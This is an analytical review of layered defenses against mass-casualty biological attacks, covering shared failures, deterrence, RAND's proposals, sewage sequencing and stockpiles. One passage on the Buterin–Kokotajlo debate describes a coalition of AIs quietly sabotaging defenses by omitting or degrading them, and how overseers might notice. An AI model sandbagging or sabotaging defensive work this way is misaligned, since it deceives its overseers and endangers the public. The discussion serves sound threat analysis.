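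Defenders can end an outbreak of a contagious disease without full coverage. Stopping a disease with a reproduction number of 3 requires preventing a little more than two-thirds of transmission. For measles, with a reproduction number of 18, the figure is more than 94%. Defenders have no such margin against noncontagious agents such as anthrax or a toxic gas, because the attacker can choose an unprotected building.

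### When layers fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the layers fail for separate reasons. A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that defeats several layers at once. Adding layers with the same weakness doesn't protect against it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the layers share a flaw that lets any attack through. The total chance of a breach then can't fall below 1%, however many layers the defender adds. With Lohn's poor layers and five attacks, going from 10 layers to 27 reduces the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce the total more than any number of extra layers would.

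This calculation assumes that the flaw is either present for every attack or for none. If each new attack instead has its own 1% chance of defeating every layer, the defender is much worse off. Any number of layers then protects no better than a single barrier that stops 99% of attempts.

Biological defenses share some obvious weaknesses. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, sequencing machines and refrigerated vaccines all need electricity, so one long blackout could disable several of them. Masks, quarantines and emergency vaccination all depend on officials and the public accepting that there is an emergency. The best addition to a set of defenses may therefore be a mediocre one that fails for different reasons than the rest. For example, a simple respirator works without electricity, and a ventilation system can run before officials agree that there is an emergency.

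Buterin says his proposed defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security without all answering to the same hostile AI. That AI must be unable to break into everyone's defenses at once. It also must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense. If one of these conditions failed, air cleaning, testing and quarantine could all fail together. Buterin thinks people can meet all three, though he admits the first is uncertain.

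*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts the essay with Kokotajlo's objections. Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, but he doubts that anyone independent would be left to prepare, because he expects power to be concentrated in one or two groups of AIs by then. In the discussion, Abram Demski makes the common-cause problem explicit. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition and would also be inventing the defenses, so they could fail to produce any defense that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it. Demski thinks that having hundreds of competing AI companies might not help much, since they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

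Tom Davidson replies that this kind of sabotage could expose the AIs. A company could ask human experts for the most promising defenses and compare their list with the AI's, and a good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo answers that people wouldn't agree on which defenses obviously belonged on the list, so an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered. Davidson concedes that companies probably wouldn't make the effort.

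These objections are strongest if a few AIs do nearly all the technical work. They are much weaker when the attackers are human terrorists, because terrorists don't design the defender's air filters. Every model of layered defense also assumes that the layers have already been funded. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people seldom build defenses in advance, and that even COVID-19 didn't lead to massive investment in fast, preemptive ones. His objection applies equally to AI and human attackers.

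### Paying for many targets

Lohn's formula gives the risk to a single target. In his example, defending against a million times as many attacks takes 27 layers instead of 10. But a country with 1,000 similar targets needs 27 layers for each one, so adding targets raises the total number of layers much faster than adding attacks does.

Defenders can avoid this multiplication if one measure covers every target. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) compares protecting targets individually with protecting them collectively through measures such as border security, public health, emergency response and intelligence. Powell's model includes shared measures of the same kind.

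Many defenses that people call broad don't meet this condition. A measure can work against many kinds of attack and still protect only one place.

| Measure | What it works against | What one purchase covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work | Nearly any planned attack | Every target, if it uncovers the plot |
| Border security | Attackers and materials from abroad | Every target inside the border |
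| Metagenomic sequencing of sewage | Known and new pathogens that reach the sewers | Everyone in the area it samples |
| A fix for a software flaw | Attacks that use that flaw | Every system that installs it |
| Indoor air cleaning | Airborne pathogens | One building |
| A respirator | Airborne pathogens | One person |

Sequencing covers a whole population at once, but it only raises an alarm that someone must then act on. A software fix is easy to copy, but when many systems share the same software, one flaw can make them all fail. Air cleaning and respirators protect people directly, but someone has to supply them to each building and each person.

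Local protection against a contagious disease helps more people than the table shows. Clean air in one office prevents infections among the workers there, and also the infections they would have passed on at home. Against a chemical, it protects only the people inside the building.

Haphuriwat and Bier built a model for dividing a budget between individual and collective protection and applied it to critical assets in Wisconsin. In some cases its solution was substantially better than the way officials had divided the money. The security specialist Schneier (2008) recommended a paper that is more skeptical of protecting individual targets. It argues that protection makes sense only when a defender can protect a whole class of targets and losing one would have very large consequences. By that standard, money spent protecting a very large number of possible targets is essentially wasted.

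Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves." He fears that hunting every possible attacker would require a single dominant power to surveil everyone, and that a powerful AI could use that surveillance system for its own ends. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better when there is a choice. But he points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible.

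## The case that preventing attempts matters more than coverage

Most people are safe from murder mainly because hardly anyone wants to kill them. Advocates of prevention think the risk of mass-casualty attacks likewise depends mostly on how many capable people try, and that deterrence, limits on dangerous materials and competent institutions keep that number down.

Halving the number of attempts reduces total risk about as much as halving each attempt's chance of success. The case for prevention therefore rests on the claim that attempts are easier to reduce in practice than success rates. Reducing attempts also lowers risk in every domain at once, including the risk from methods that no defender has thought of.

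The number of attempts depends on how many people have the means to attack and what share of them try. If 10,000 people have the means and one in 10,000 tries each year, the defender faces one attempt a year. If cheaper technology gives a million people the means and the share stays the same, the defender faces 100. Restricting materials and information limits how many people have the means, and deterrence reduces the share who try.

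### Why so few people have tried

Armies and terrorists have almost never used biological agents. After a 2026 workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that there is "no good explanation" for this (CGSR, 2026). Technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak. Attackers may expect bombs or chemicals to work better, or the taboo against biological weapons may be stronger than people usually assume.

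Coverage can't explain why biological attacks have been rare, because no country has come close to protecting its people against every pathogen. This is probably the best evidence that preventing attempts matters more than coverage. But it is also a problem for that view, because governments can hardly maintain restraint among potential attackers if nobody understands why it exists.

Restraint also seems to vary with the type of attacker. CNAS (2024) considered large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, although the Soviet Union had built an enormous program. By contrast, lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks. According to an annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in 2025 that advances in biotechnology don't automatically lead to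 new national weapons programs.

The longer historical record somewhat supports this view. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks occur or how much damage they do. Computing has become about 10 million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, only somewhat faster than the economy. Deaths in war, as a share of population, varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes.

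One possible reason is that attackers usually have to defend something too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier may not give either side much of an advantage. If so, anyone who predicts that AI or biotechnology will change the offense-defense balance has to explain why earlier technological revolutions didn't.

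But war deaths are a poor measure of that balance because they also depend on politics and on how leaders adjust to new weapons. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders again in the First World War. The average among states can also stay stable while individuals become able to do much more harm. One person with a modern rifle can kill far more people in a few minutes than one person with a sword could.

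Averages over past conflicts are even weaker evidence about rare extremes. If a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 54% chance of seeing none between 1400 and 2013. Cheap genetic engineering is much newer, and even a 1% annual risk would leave an 82% chance of no catastrophe in twenty years. The record is decent evidence that attacks don't automatically multiply as tools get cheaper, but it can't rule out a small yearly chance of something far worse than anything in it.

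### Deterrence by denial and by resilience

Deterrence by punishment threatens attackers with retaliation, while deterrence by denial persuades them that an attack would probably fail. Buterin hopes broad defenses would have the latter effect on a hostile AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, urges the US military to help make mass biological attacks "so ineffective as to be futile." It argues the COVID-19 pandemic showed that the components of such a defense already exist, even if governments used them imperfectly.

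The US military's National Defense University has developed a framework for deterring biological weapons that relies less on denial. The university and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency presented it to more than 100 senior officials in March 2026 (Tune, 2026, *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*). In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, published that month, DiEuliis, who co-wrote the framework, and Giordano (2026) call denial necessary but insufficient because it is reactive. The damage done before detectors and medical countermeasures take effect may be all that the attacker wanted.

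DiEuliis and Giordano would add two kinds of action against weapons programs themselves. Disruption means interfering with a particular program, for example by seizing materials, imposing sanctions or attacking its computers. Diminishment means gradually reducing a rival's capacity to build such weapons by limiting its access to specialized equipment, materials and expertise. They acknowledge that these actions could push programs further into hiding or hold back useful research. Restricting advanced sequencing machines, as they suggest, could also weaken defense elsewhere, because other countries need the same kind of machines to detect outbreaks.

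Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a different addition. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers will lose interest if they can see that a country would limit the harm and recover quickly. Unlike punishment, this doesn't require the country to identify the attacker, which can be difficult because a biological attack may be covert or look like a natural outbreak. They recommend, among other measures, a nationwide monitoring system and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency.

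The disagreement is partly about terminology. DiEuliis and Giordano classify disease surveillance and medical countermeasures as denial, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues as part of resilience.

Under either name, these defenses may have to be very good before they deter anyone. Suppose a government values a successful attack at 100 and expects to lose 10 by trying, whatever the result. With a 20% chance of success, the attack has an expected net value of 10. If better defenses cut the chance to 12%, the net value is still 2, so the government goes ahead. At 8%, it would expect to lose 2, so it gives up. The cut from 20% to 12% prevents no attempts, although it would still save lives.

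To be deterred, attackers also have to know about the defenses and believe they work, which is a problem for a defender who wants to conceal the gaps. Success is hard to measure, because a government that abandons a secret plan rarely discloses it.

### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August 2026 report on AI-aided biological weapons focuses on stopping attackers before they release anything. It covers only events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put reported COVID-19 deaths at 7 million or more, so if scale is measured in deaths, such an event would kill at least 70 million people.

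According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the report recommends nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter attackers. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that scientists could share the riskiest biological data through tiered access, so that legitimate researchers could still use them. The report also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

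Another proposal is to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Suppose one in 1,000 innocent customers asks an AI system something alarming, and one in 1,000 places an alarming order for DNA. Either sign alone would produce far too many false alarms. If the two were unrelated, only one innocent customer in a million would show both signs. Pooling would help less than this suggests, because scientists who ask about a pathogen may well order its genes too.

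RAND sorts attackers into six profiles, from individuals and small groups with few resources to states whose AI and biology research nearly matches that of the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state, which has to be deterred instead. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

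These differences make a simple count of attempts misleading. Ten lone attackers who each have a 0.1% chance of success pose a combined risk of about 1%. One state program with a 30% chance poses 30 times that risk, so preventing it would matter far more than preventing the other ten attempts. However, a state has more reason than a lone attacker to fear a pandemic it can't control.

Restricting materials is promising because AI can't replace them. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) argues that even with AI, people still need vital parts of the biology supply chain to manufacture a virus. But he also expects the necessary teams to keep shrinking. The share of designed proteins that bind to their target rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to half in 2025. Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, still regards being able to counter pandemics of known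 viruses as the cornerstone of defense.

Restrictions also have a coverage problem. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. Suppliers are easier to cover than possible targets because there are far fewer of them, but they operate in many countries. ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), RAND's lead author urges governments to start before anyone demonstrates that such weapons work.

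### How a defense can make another attack safer

The Course Correct's essay on the offense-defense balance argues against the idea that governments can make the world safer simply by speeding up defensive technology. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, it says there is no single balance to improve, and it adds that even one pair of rivals has two balances, depending on which rival attacks.

In the essay's example of three countries, Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to stop it, a balance of 3 to 1 in favor of defense. Countryland is so exposed that Nationplace could attack it for one-sixth of the cost of defending it, a balance of 1 to 6. Multiplying the two gives a compound balance of 1 to 2, so both countries have a comparative advantage in attacking. Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which raises the second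 balance to 1 to 1 and the compound balance to 3 to 1 in favor of defense.

The Course Correct then adds a third country, Stateground, which has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious pathogen but never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls keep infected people in as well as armies out, so a disease attack is now much safer for Stateground. If the balance between these two countries becomes 1 to 50, the geometric mean of 1 to 50 and 3 to 1 is about 1 to 4. The walls have made Countryland safer from Nationplace but left the three countries as a group more inclined to attack.

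The figures are invented, and the example works only if walls stop nearly all travel, including travel through other countries. The essay also mentions some ways to avoid the danger, such as an alliance between Countryland and Stateground. But attackers' fear that an outbreak will spread back to them is a real restraint, which CNAS's point about imprecise weapons partly reflects. Like the walls, better vaccines could weaken that restraint if an attacker could protect its own population and its victims couldn't protect theirs. Sharing defenses widely would then be safer than letting one country get far ahead.

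This criticism matters much less for lone terrorists, as the essay largely accepts, because cleaner office air won't provoke them into an arms race. The essay mainly disputes the expectation that technology will keep the peace between governments. It argues for relying more on institutions to do this by building alliances and by investigating and stopping threats.

### Whether institutions can do the job

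Some of those institutions are shrinking. Another article in War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has taken steps to downsize or eliminate several federal bodies working on unconventional weapons, including the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. A single budget can eliminate defenses that depend on expert staff, whereas an air filter already in place keeps working until it needs replacing.

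Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that institutions are an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. They expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI itself. For example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make testing quicker. Trials would also delay a vaccine against a pathogen used in an attack, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a national authority to run emergency trials.

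Kapoor and colleagues differ from many advocates of prevention about restricting access. They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, so they want protections beyond aligning the models and limiting who has them. They call resilience the most neglected of these protections and say it must become central. Their argument is about AI risks in general, but if they are right about access, limits on AI models will do less to keep down the number of capable attackers, and defense will depend more on controlling physical materials and limiting the harm.

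### Attackers who can't be deterred

Deterrence can't reduce attempts below the number made by people who don't respond to it. If one in five would-be attackers doesn't care about punishment or failure, deterring everyone else still leaves a fifth of the attempts. Preventing those requires blocking access, which RAND's profiles suggest works best against people with little training or money.

A rich, skilled group that welcomes mass death would therefore be the hardest case, since it would be difficult to both block and deter. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, fit that description fairly closely. It had money and trained scientists, and its leader preached that the world was about to end. The cult also tried biological weapons, but those attempts aren't known to have killed anyone. Deterrence didn't stop the cult from trying,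 but technical difficulty protected people, and better tools are more likely to erode that protection than any other.

Other people could cause a disaster by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may draw more hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and inexperienced newcomers into work with dangerous materials. Threats of retaliation don't deter someone who doesn't expect to release anything. Training, inspections and safer laboratories can make such accidents rarer, but once a contagious pathogen escapes, it spreads the same way as one released on purpose.

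## Whether a spreading pathogen can be detected early enough

Detection eases the defender's coverage problem because a contagious pathogen spreads. An attacker can release it in any town, but a pandemic will eventually reach people who use large airports, clinics and city sewers. A defender can monitor a few of those places without having to guess where the attack will begin.

How many places a defender has to watch depends on the goal. To contain an outbreak in the city where it started, officials would have to find it while it was still small, which would take sampling nearly everywhere. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, set the looser goal of warning the whole country in time to take precautions. Their system could miss the first weeks of an outbreak and still meet that goal, but it wouldn't diagnose anyone or find the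 source.

None of this helps against an agent that doesn't spread between people. Anthrax spores drift with the wind and then settle, so a detector has to be downwind of the release.

### Air samplers that tested for listed agents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built its BioWatch program for that harder case. BioWatch began in 2003 and consisted of hundreds of air collectors in about 30 large cities, according to Defense Daily. Workers took the samples to local laboratories every day, where technicians tested them for a small number of agents. The program therefore had the coverage problem, because it could detect only those agents, and only if they blew past a collector.

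Results from BioWatch could take up to 36 hours. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had tried to develop an automatic version that would take less than six hours but canceled it in April 2014. GAO also found that DHS had never set performance requirements for judging BioWatch's test results, according to ExecutiveGov. DHS disputed some of GAO's characterizations but accepted all four of its recommendations, and told NPR (2015) that BioWatch remained a critical part of the country's defense.

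A national commission on biodefense was harsher, saying that BioWatch cost $80 million a year and had never consistently shown that it worked in the field, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*. Sick people arriving at hospitals would probably raise the alarm first. An alarm after 36 hours could, in principle, still come in time to treat people who had inhaled anthrax. The lack of evidence that the alarm was reliable was a more serious failing than the delay.

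DHS then planned a replacement, BD21, that would combine several kinds of sensor with anomaly-detection software, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021). Nextgov's *U.S. Biothreat Monitoring Improved But Needs Technological Upgrades* (2022) reports that BD21's aerosol detector often gave false positives. This is a serious defect because the device is meant for train stations and sporting events, where each alarm could force an evacuation.

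### From a sample to an alarm

Most laboratories that test sewage use PCR, which copies and detects a chosen stretch of genetic material. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but the laboratory must choose the pathogen beforehand. The Center for Health Security (2026) places PCR at one end of a spectrum and metagenomic sequencing at the other. Hospital panels that test for many infections at once lie in between. Patel and colleagues discuss one that covers 22 common respiratory pathogens and would probably miss a new virus unless it closely resembled one of them.

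Metagenomic sequencing begins with a sample containing material from many people, such as sewage or pooled nasal swabs. Technicians extract the genetic material and convert it into a form the sequencing machine can read, usually by turning RNA into DNA. Viruses store their genes in several forms, and if technicians skip the preparation step for one form, they can miss a whole category of virus. The machine then sequences millions or billions of short fragments, called reads.

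Software sets aside reads that match known organisms or the usual background and compares the rest with earlier samples. A segment that matches nothing known and keeps appearing deserves investigation. Sequencing errors also create unfamiliar segments, but random errors seldom create the same one several days in a row. Patel and colleagues would worry more about a segment that appeared in several kinds of sample, became more common over time or showed signs of genetic engineering.

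Somebody then has to decide how many sightings justify an alarm. A lower threshold gives earlier warning and more false alarms. Suppose a national system raised one false alarm a month, and a real attack of this kind came once in 50 years. Officials would face 600 false alarms for each real one, and would have good reason to doubt every alarm. They could wait to see whether the signal grew, but the number of people infected might double every three days while they waited.

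Experts also have to spend time reviewing suspicious sequencing reads. SecureBio (2026), an American nonprofit, reports that its reviewers risked having more flagged reads than they could handle until AI models took over the clear-cut cases, which cut the reviewers' workload by about 80%.

### How many reads it takes

Patel and colleagues estimate how many times a day a system would see one particular segment of a pathogen's genome:

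sightings = r × a × I × 2^(−t/T) × f

Here r is the number of reads per day, a is the share of reads that would come from the pathogen if everyone sampled had it, and I is the share of people infected when the result arrives. The next term corrects for the t days that processing takes. Infections double every T days, so fewer people were infected when technicians took the sample. Finally, f is the share of the pathogen's reads that include the segment in question.

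If 1% of people have a disease and 0.1% of the reads from an infected person's nasal swab belong to the pathogen, a system that sequences 515 million reads a day from swabs would get about 5,150 reads from the pathogen. With a one-day delay and infections doubling every 1.6 days, that falls to about 3,340. Each read is about 1,000 genetic letters long and the pathogen's genome has 30,000, so about 3% of these reads include any given 100-letter segment. The segment therefore appears about 100 times, the threshold set by Patel and colleagues.

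Sewage is harder to work with because nearly all the genetic material in it comes from something other than the pathogen. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues measured this difficulty using 481 samples from four earlier studies. They estimated how many local people had each of 11 viruses when the samples were taken, then calculated what share of reads each virus would contribute at a given level of infection.

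If 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in a given week, the virus would account for between 0.4 and 240 of every billion sequencing reads from wastewater, depending on the study. Grimm and colleagues suspect that this range reflects differences in laboratory methods and in the sewers, such as how much stormwater dilutes the waste and how long the waste takes to reach the treatment plant. Norovirus, a stomach virus that people shed in their stool, was much easier to detect.

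They then estimated the annual cost of monitoring one site closely enough to collect 100 reads from a virus before a given share of people had caught it.

| Virus and share of people infected by detection | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, 1% | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, 0.01% | $141,000 | $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, 1% | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, 0.01% | $2.0 million | over $1 billion |
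| SARS-CoV-2, 0.01%, with enrichment | $69,100 | $287,000 |

Enrichment uses molecular probes to pull out material from chosen viruses before sequencing. It greatly lowers the cost, but the probes target about 40 known respiratory viruses and may make the system less sensitive to unknown ones. The cheapest way to find a virus early therefore relies on a list of known viruses, which metagenomic sequencing was supposed to make unnecessary.

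The other estimates may also be optimistic for a truly new pathogen. Grimm and colleagues count any read from the virus toward the 100, but software can't easily group those reads if nobody has identified the virus. Patel and colleagues require the same segment to appear 100 times, which takes several hundred times as many reads from the pathogen with the short fragments found in sewage.

### RAND's silent scenario

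Patel and colleagues designed their system around an extreme case, an airborne virus that causes no symptoms for months or years after infection. Infections double every 1.6 days, roughly the pace at which COVID-19 seemed to spread in China after the government dropped its strict controls in December 2022. Starting from a single case, half of all Americans would have the virus by day 44. Patel and colleagues aren't sure any pathogen could spread that fast without making people ill, but they know of no reason it would be impossible, and they wanted a margin of safety.

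The alarm has to come early enough for the government to distribute respirators and air cleaners to essential workers. Patel and colleagues allow a week for this. Infections double about 4.4 times in a week, so the system must detect the virus before 2.4% of the population has caught it. They set a stricter limit of 1%, or about 3.4 million people.

One proposal would collect 10,000 nasal swabs a day from volunteers around the United States, along with toilet waste from airplanes at ten major international airports. The airplane waste would give early warning of an outbreak that began abroad, but it could be slow to reveal one that began in the United States, and the swabs help fill that gap.

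The report gives inconsistent figures for how much sequencing this requires. Its summary recommends 145 billion short reads a day from the airports and 16 million long reads from the swabs, but its detailed calculation gives 90 billion short reads and 515 million long reads. The difference is critical for the swabs, because at 16 million reads a day the formula gives about three sightings of a segment instead of 100.

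Based on the detailed calculation, Patel and colleagues estimate that the swab system would cost about $129 million a year and the airport system about $131 million, assuming that staff, data storage and all other expenses together cost about as much as the sequencing. The two systems combined would cost a little more than three times what BioWatch did, and could in principle find an unlisted pathogen anywhere in the country.

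The airport figure depends heavily on the assumption that a virus carried by 1% of people supplies one in every million reads. That is about four times the highest share that Grimm and colleagues estimated for SARS-CoV-2 in city sewage. If their highest estimate were right, the airports would need four times as many reads and the annual bill would approach $520 million, which the federal government could still afford. With their lowest estimate, the system would need more than 2,000 times as many reads and would be unworkable. But airplane waste is probably better than city sewage, because in preliminary work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, SecureBio found that human viruses made up a much larger fraction of the reads from airplanes.

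### What a month of warning is worth

A slower pathogen gives defenders more time. If infections double every three days and a detection system detects the disease when 0.1% of the world's population has caught it, the disease would need about ten more doublings, or 30 days, to reach nearly everyone. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the last doublings would take longer.

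A detection system could meet this demanding target and the outbreak could still be one of the worst disasters in modern history, because about 8 million people would already have the disease when the alarm came. If it killed one in ten of them, 800,000 people would die even if all transmission stopped that day. If it killed nearly all of them, the death toll would be about the same as the reported toll from COVID-19.

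Those figures also assume that the result is available immediately. If technicians collect the decisive sample when 8 million people are infected, infections keep growing while they process it.

| Time from sample to result | People infected when the result arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 16 million |
| 7 days | 40 million |
| 14 days | 200 million |

The process has been taking about 14 days at SecureBio, which has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to reduce it to three. Most of the planned time savings would come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and quicker data processing rather than new science. Cutting 11 days would reduce the number of people infected by the time of the alarm about 13-fold, a larger gain than most improvements in sensitivity could offer. To get the same head start without working faster, the laboratory would have to detect the pathogen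 at one-thirteenth of the prevalence, which would take about 13 times as many reads.

Local levels can also differ a good deal from a worldwide average of 0.1%. A monitored city near the source would pass that level long before the world did, so the alarm would come earlier. If the outbreak began far from any monitored site, the pathogen could be common elsewhere before the first sampled city reached the threshold.

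Sequencing helps most when a disease spreads without obvious symptoms. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modeled three ways of deciding when to sequence samples in a military population. For a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2, routine environmental sampling performed better than using wearable sensors that detect changes in the body or waiting for patients with symptoms. Its advantage was smaller when the disease was highly transmissible, when few cases were asymptomatic, or when infected people became infectious quickly.

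Earlier warning may help only modestly in an ordinary pandemic. Using a model based on COVID-19, *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (Lima, Lim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that environmental monitoring would reduce first-year deaths from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people, or by about 11%. It still put the net benefit at $1,620 per person, which would easily justify the cost of any system described here.

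### Networks running in late 2026

CASPER, a coalition that includes SecureBio and several university laboratories, is the largest metagenomic sequencing effort in American sewage. By December 2025 it had sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. Those sites serve about 13 million people, roughly 4% of the US population. Lungfish (2026), a wastewater sequencing group, reported weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states.

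CASPER has identified measles in sewage from an area of more than a million people that had a single known case. It has also found a strain of mumps used in a vaccine outside the United States, probably shed by someone who had been vaccinated shortly before flying in. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times, and on one occasion it notified local health officials within seven days of collecting the sample. But SecureBio cautions that measuring the network's sensitivity to measles would also require counting the cases it missed.

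These were also viruses that the software could already recognize. Patel and colleagues suggest a series of tougher tests, from finding simulated outbreaks hidden in real data to using the whole system to catch new variants of common viruses before they become widespread. Passing the last test would be much better evidence than finding measles. Detection also depends on the laboratory methods, and the main protocols that the Nucleic Acid Observatory describes for CASPER focus on viruses. SecureBio has tried sequencing bacteria from nasal swabs but set the work aside for lack of capacity.

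The existing networks are also small compared with RAND's design. SecureBio's swab program in Boston had collected about 16,000 swabs by March 2026, fewer than RAND's system would collect in two days. The OpenAI Foundation grant should raise SecureBio's sequencing to 80 billion pairs of reads a week. If each pair counts as one read, that is about an eighth of what Patel and colleagues calculate for the ten airports. SecureBio says that robust protection for a country would require significantly more money and effort.

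Other countries are expanding their wastewater monitoring too. The UK Health Security Agency has tested sewage for polio for four years and is now spending £3 million to broaden the program to test a single sample for many pathogens, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026). Barron's *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* notes that dozens of countries monitor wastewater, but most public health monitoring still relies on PCR tests for chosen targets, according to Matus and Harrison's *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (2026). Their company, Biobot, ran a metagenomic program during the 2026 World Cup to see whether it could detect viruses that visitors brought in. Scientists have scheduled a single day of coordinated sampling around the world for March 31, 2027, according to the University of Bath's *Global initiative will harness wastewater as an early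 warning system* (2026), but an alarm system has to take samples continually.

### Acting on an alarm

Governments can act quickly on an outbreak they recognize. When Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, broke out in Uganda in 2026, the country detected it in six days, notified the authorities in less than one more day, and completed its early response within another two, according to the Pandora Report (2026). In the roughly nine days this took, infections that double every three days would grow eightfold, and at RAND's 1.6-day doubling time they would grow nearly 50-fold.

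Bundibugyo virus causes severe illness, so Ugandan officials knew they needed to act. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, though, an unfamiliar sequence in sewage doesn't reveal how severe the disease is, especially if nobody has symptoms yet. Scientists can use the sequence to design a PCR test and find out who is infected, but those people may all feel well. Officials would then have to ask an apparently healthy population to wear respirators and stay home because of what the virus might do months later.

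RAND's analysis assumes a nearly ideal response, with little bureaucratic delay and wide public compliance. In the silent scenario, detection at 1% leaves about nine days before half the population has caught the virus. If officials took a week to confirm that the threat was real, they would have about two days left to get respirators to essential workers.

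## Whether stockpiles and physical barriers can contain any pathogen

Once officials believe an alarm, they need supplies to distribute. A government can stockpile medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and antidotes) or physical barriers such as respirators and air cleaners. Most medical countermeasures work against only one pathogen or a few of its relatives, so any stockpile of them has the coverage problem. Barriers keep particles out of people's lungs largely regardless of which pathogen the particles carry.

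### Medicines for listed agents

The US smallpox reserve shows what a stockpile can do against a listed agent. Nobody catches smallpox naturally anymore, so the reserve mainly protects against a deliberate or accidental release. The US government agreed to buy about $170 million of smallpox vaccine in one year, under a deal that could reach nearly $2.8 billion over ten, according to AllOnGeorgia's *US to Purchase $170 Million in Smallpox Vaccines for Stockpiling*. The government also has a newer vaccine, Jynneos, and two licensed drugs. These preparations give an attacker a reason to choose something other than smallpox.

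The reserve has also helped against mpox, a relative of smallpox that wasn't its main target. Jynneos protects against mpox, and officials used stockpiled doses during the 2022 outbreak. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that runs the stockpile, now plans to replace those doses, according to its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026).

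Existing countermeasures cover Ebola less well. The budget plan lists it among ten biological agents that are official material threats, along with anthrax and plague, but the licensed vaccine and treatments work only against the Zaire species of the virus. When the related Bundibugyo virus broke out in 2026, the United States had no licensed product for it, and ASPR planned to start developing candidates during the outbreak. An attacker could exploit the same kind of gap with a designed variant.

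Officials know that the list reflects judgment. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how agencies narrow it using intelligence about adversaries and estimates of where new pathogens might emerge.

The US government is also paying to develop drugs that would cover a whole family of viruses. In August 2026 it raised the prize money for such antivirals to $150 million and gave nine teams $2.5 million each, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). The teams are working on two families, which include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. No broad-spectrum drug is approved for any of those viruses yet, and the winners are still looking for promising compounds.

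### How fast a city can hand out antibiotics

Doctors know how to treat anthrax, the stockpile holds antibiotics for it, and it doesn't spread from person to person. A large release could still kill a great many people, because the antibiotics have to reach people who were exposed before they become seriously ill.

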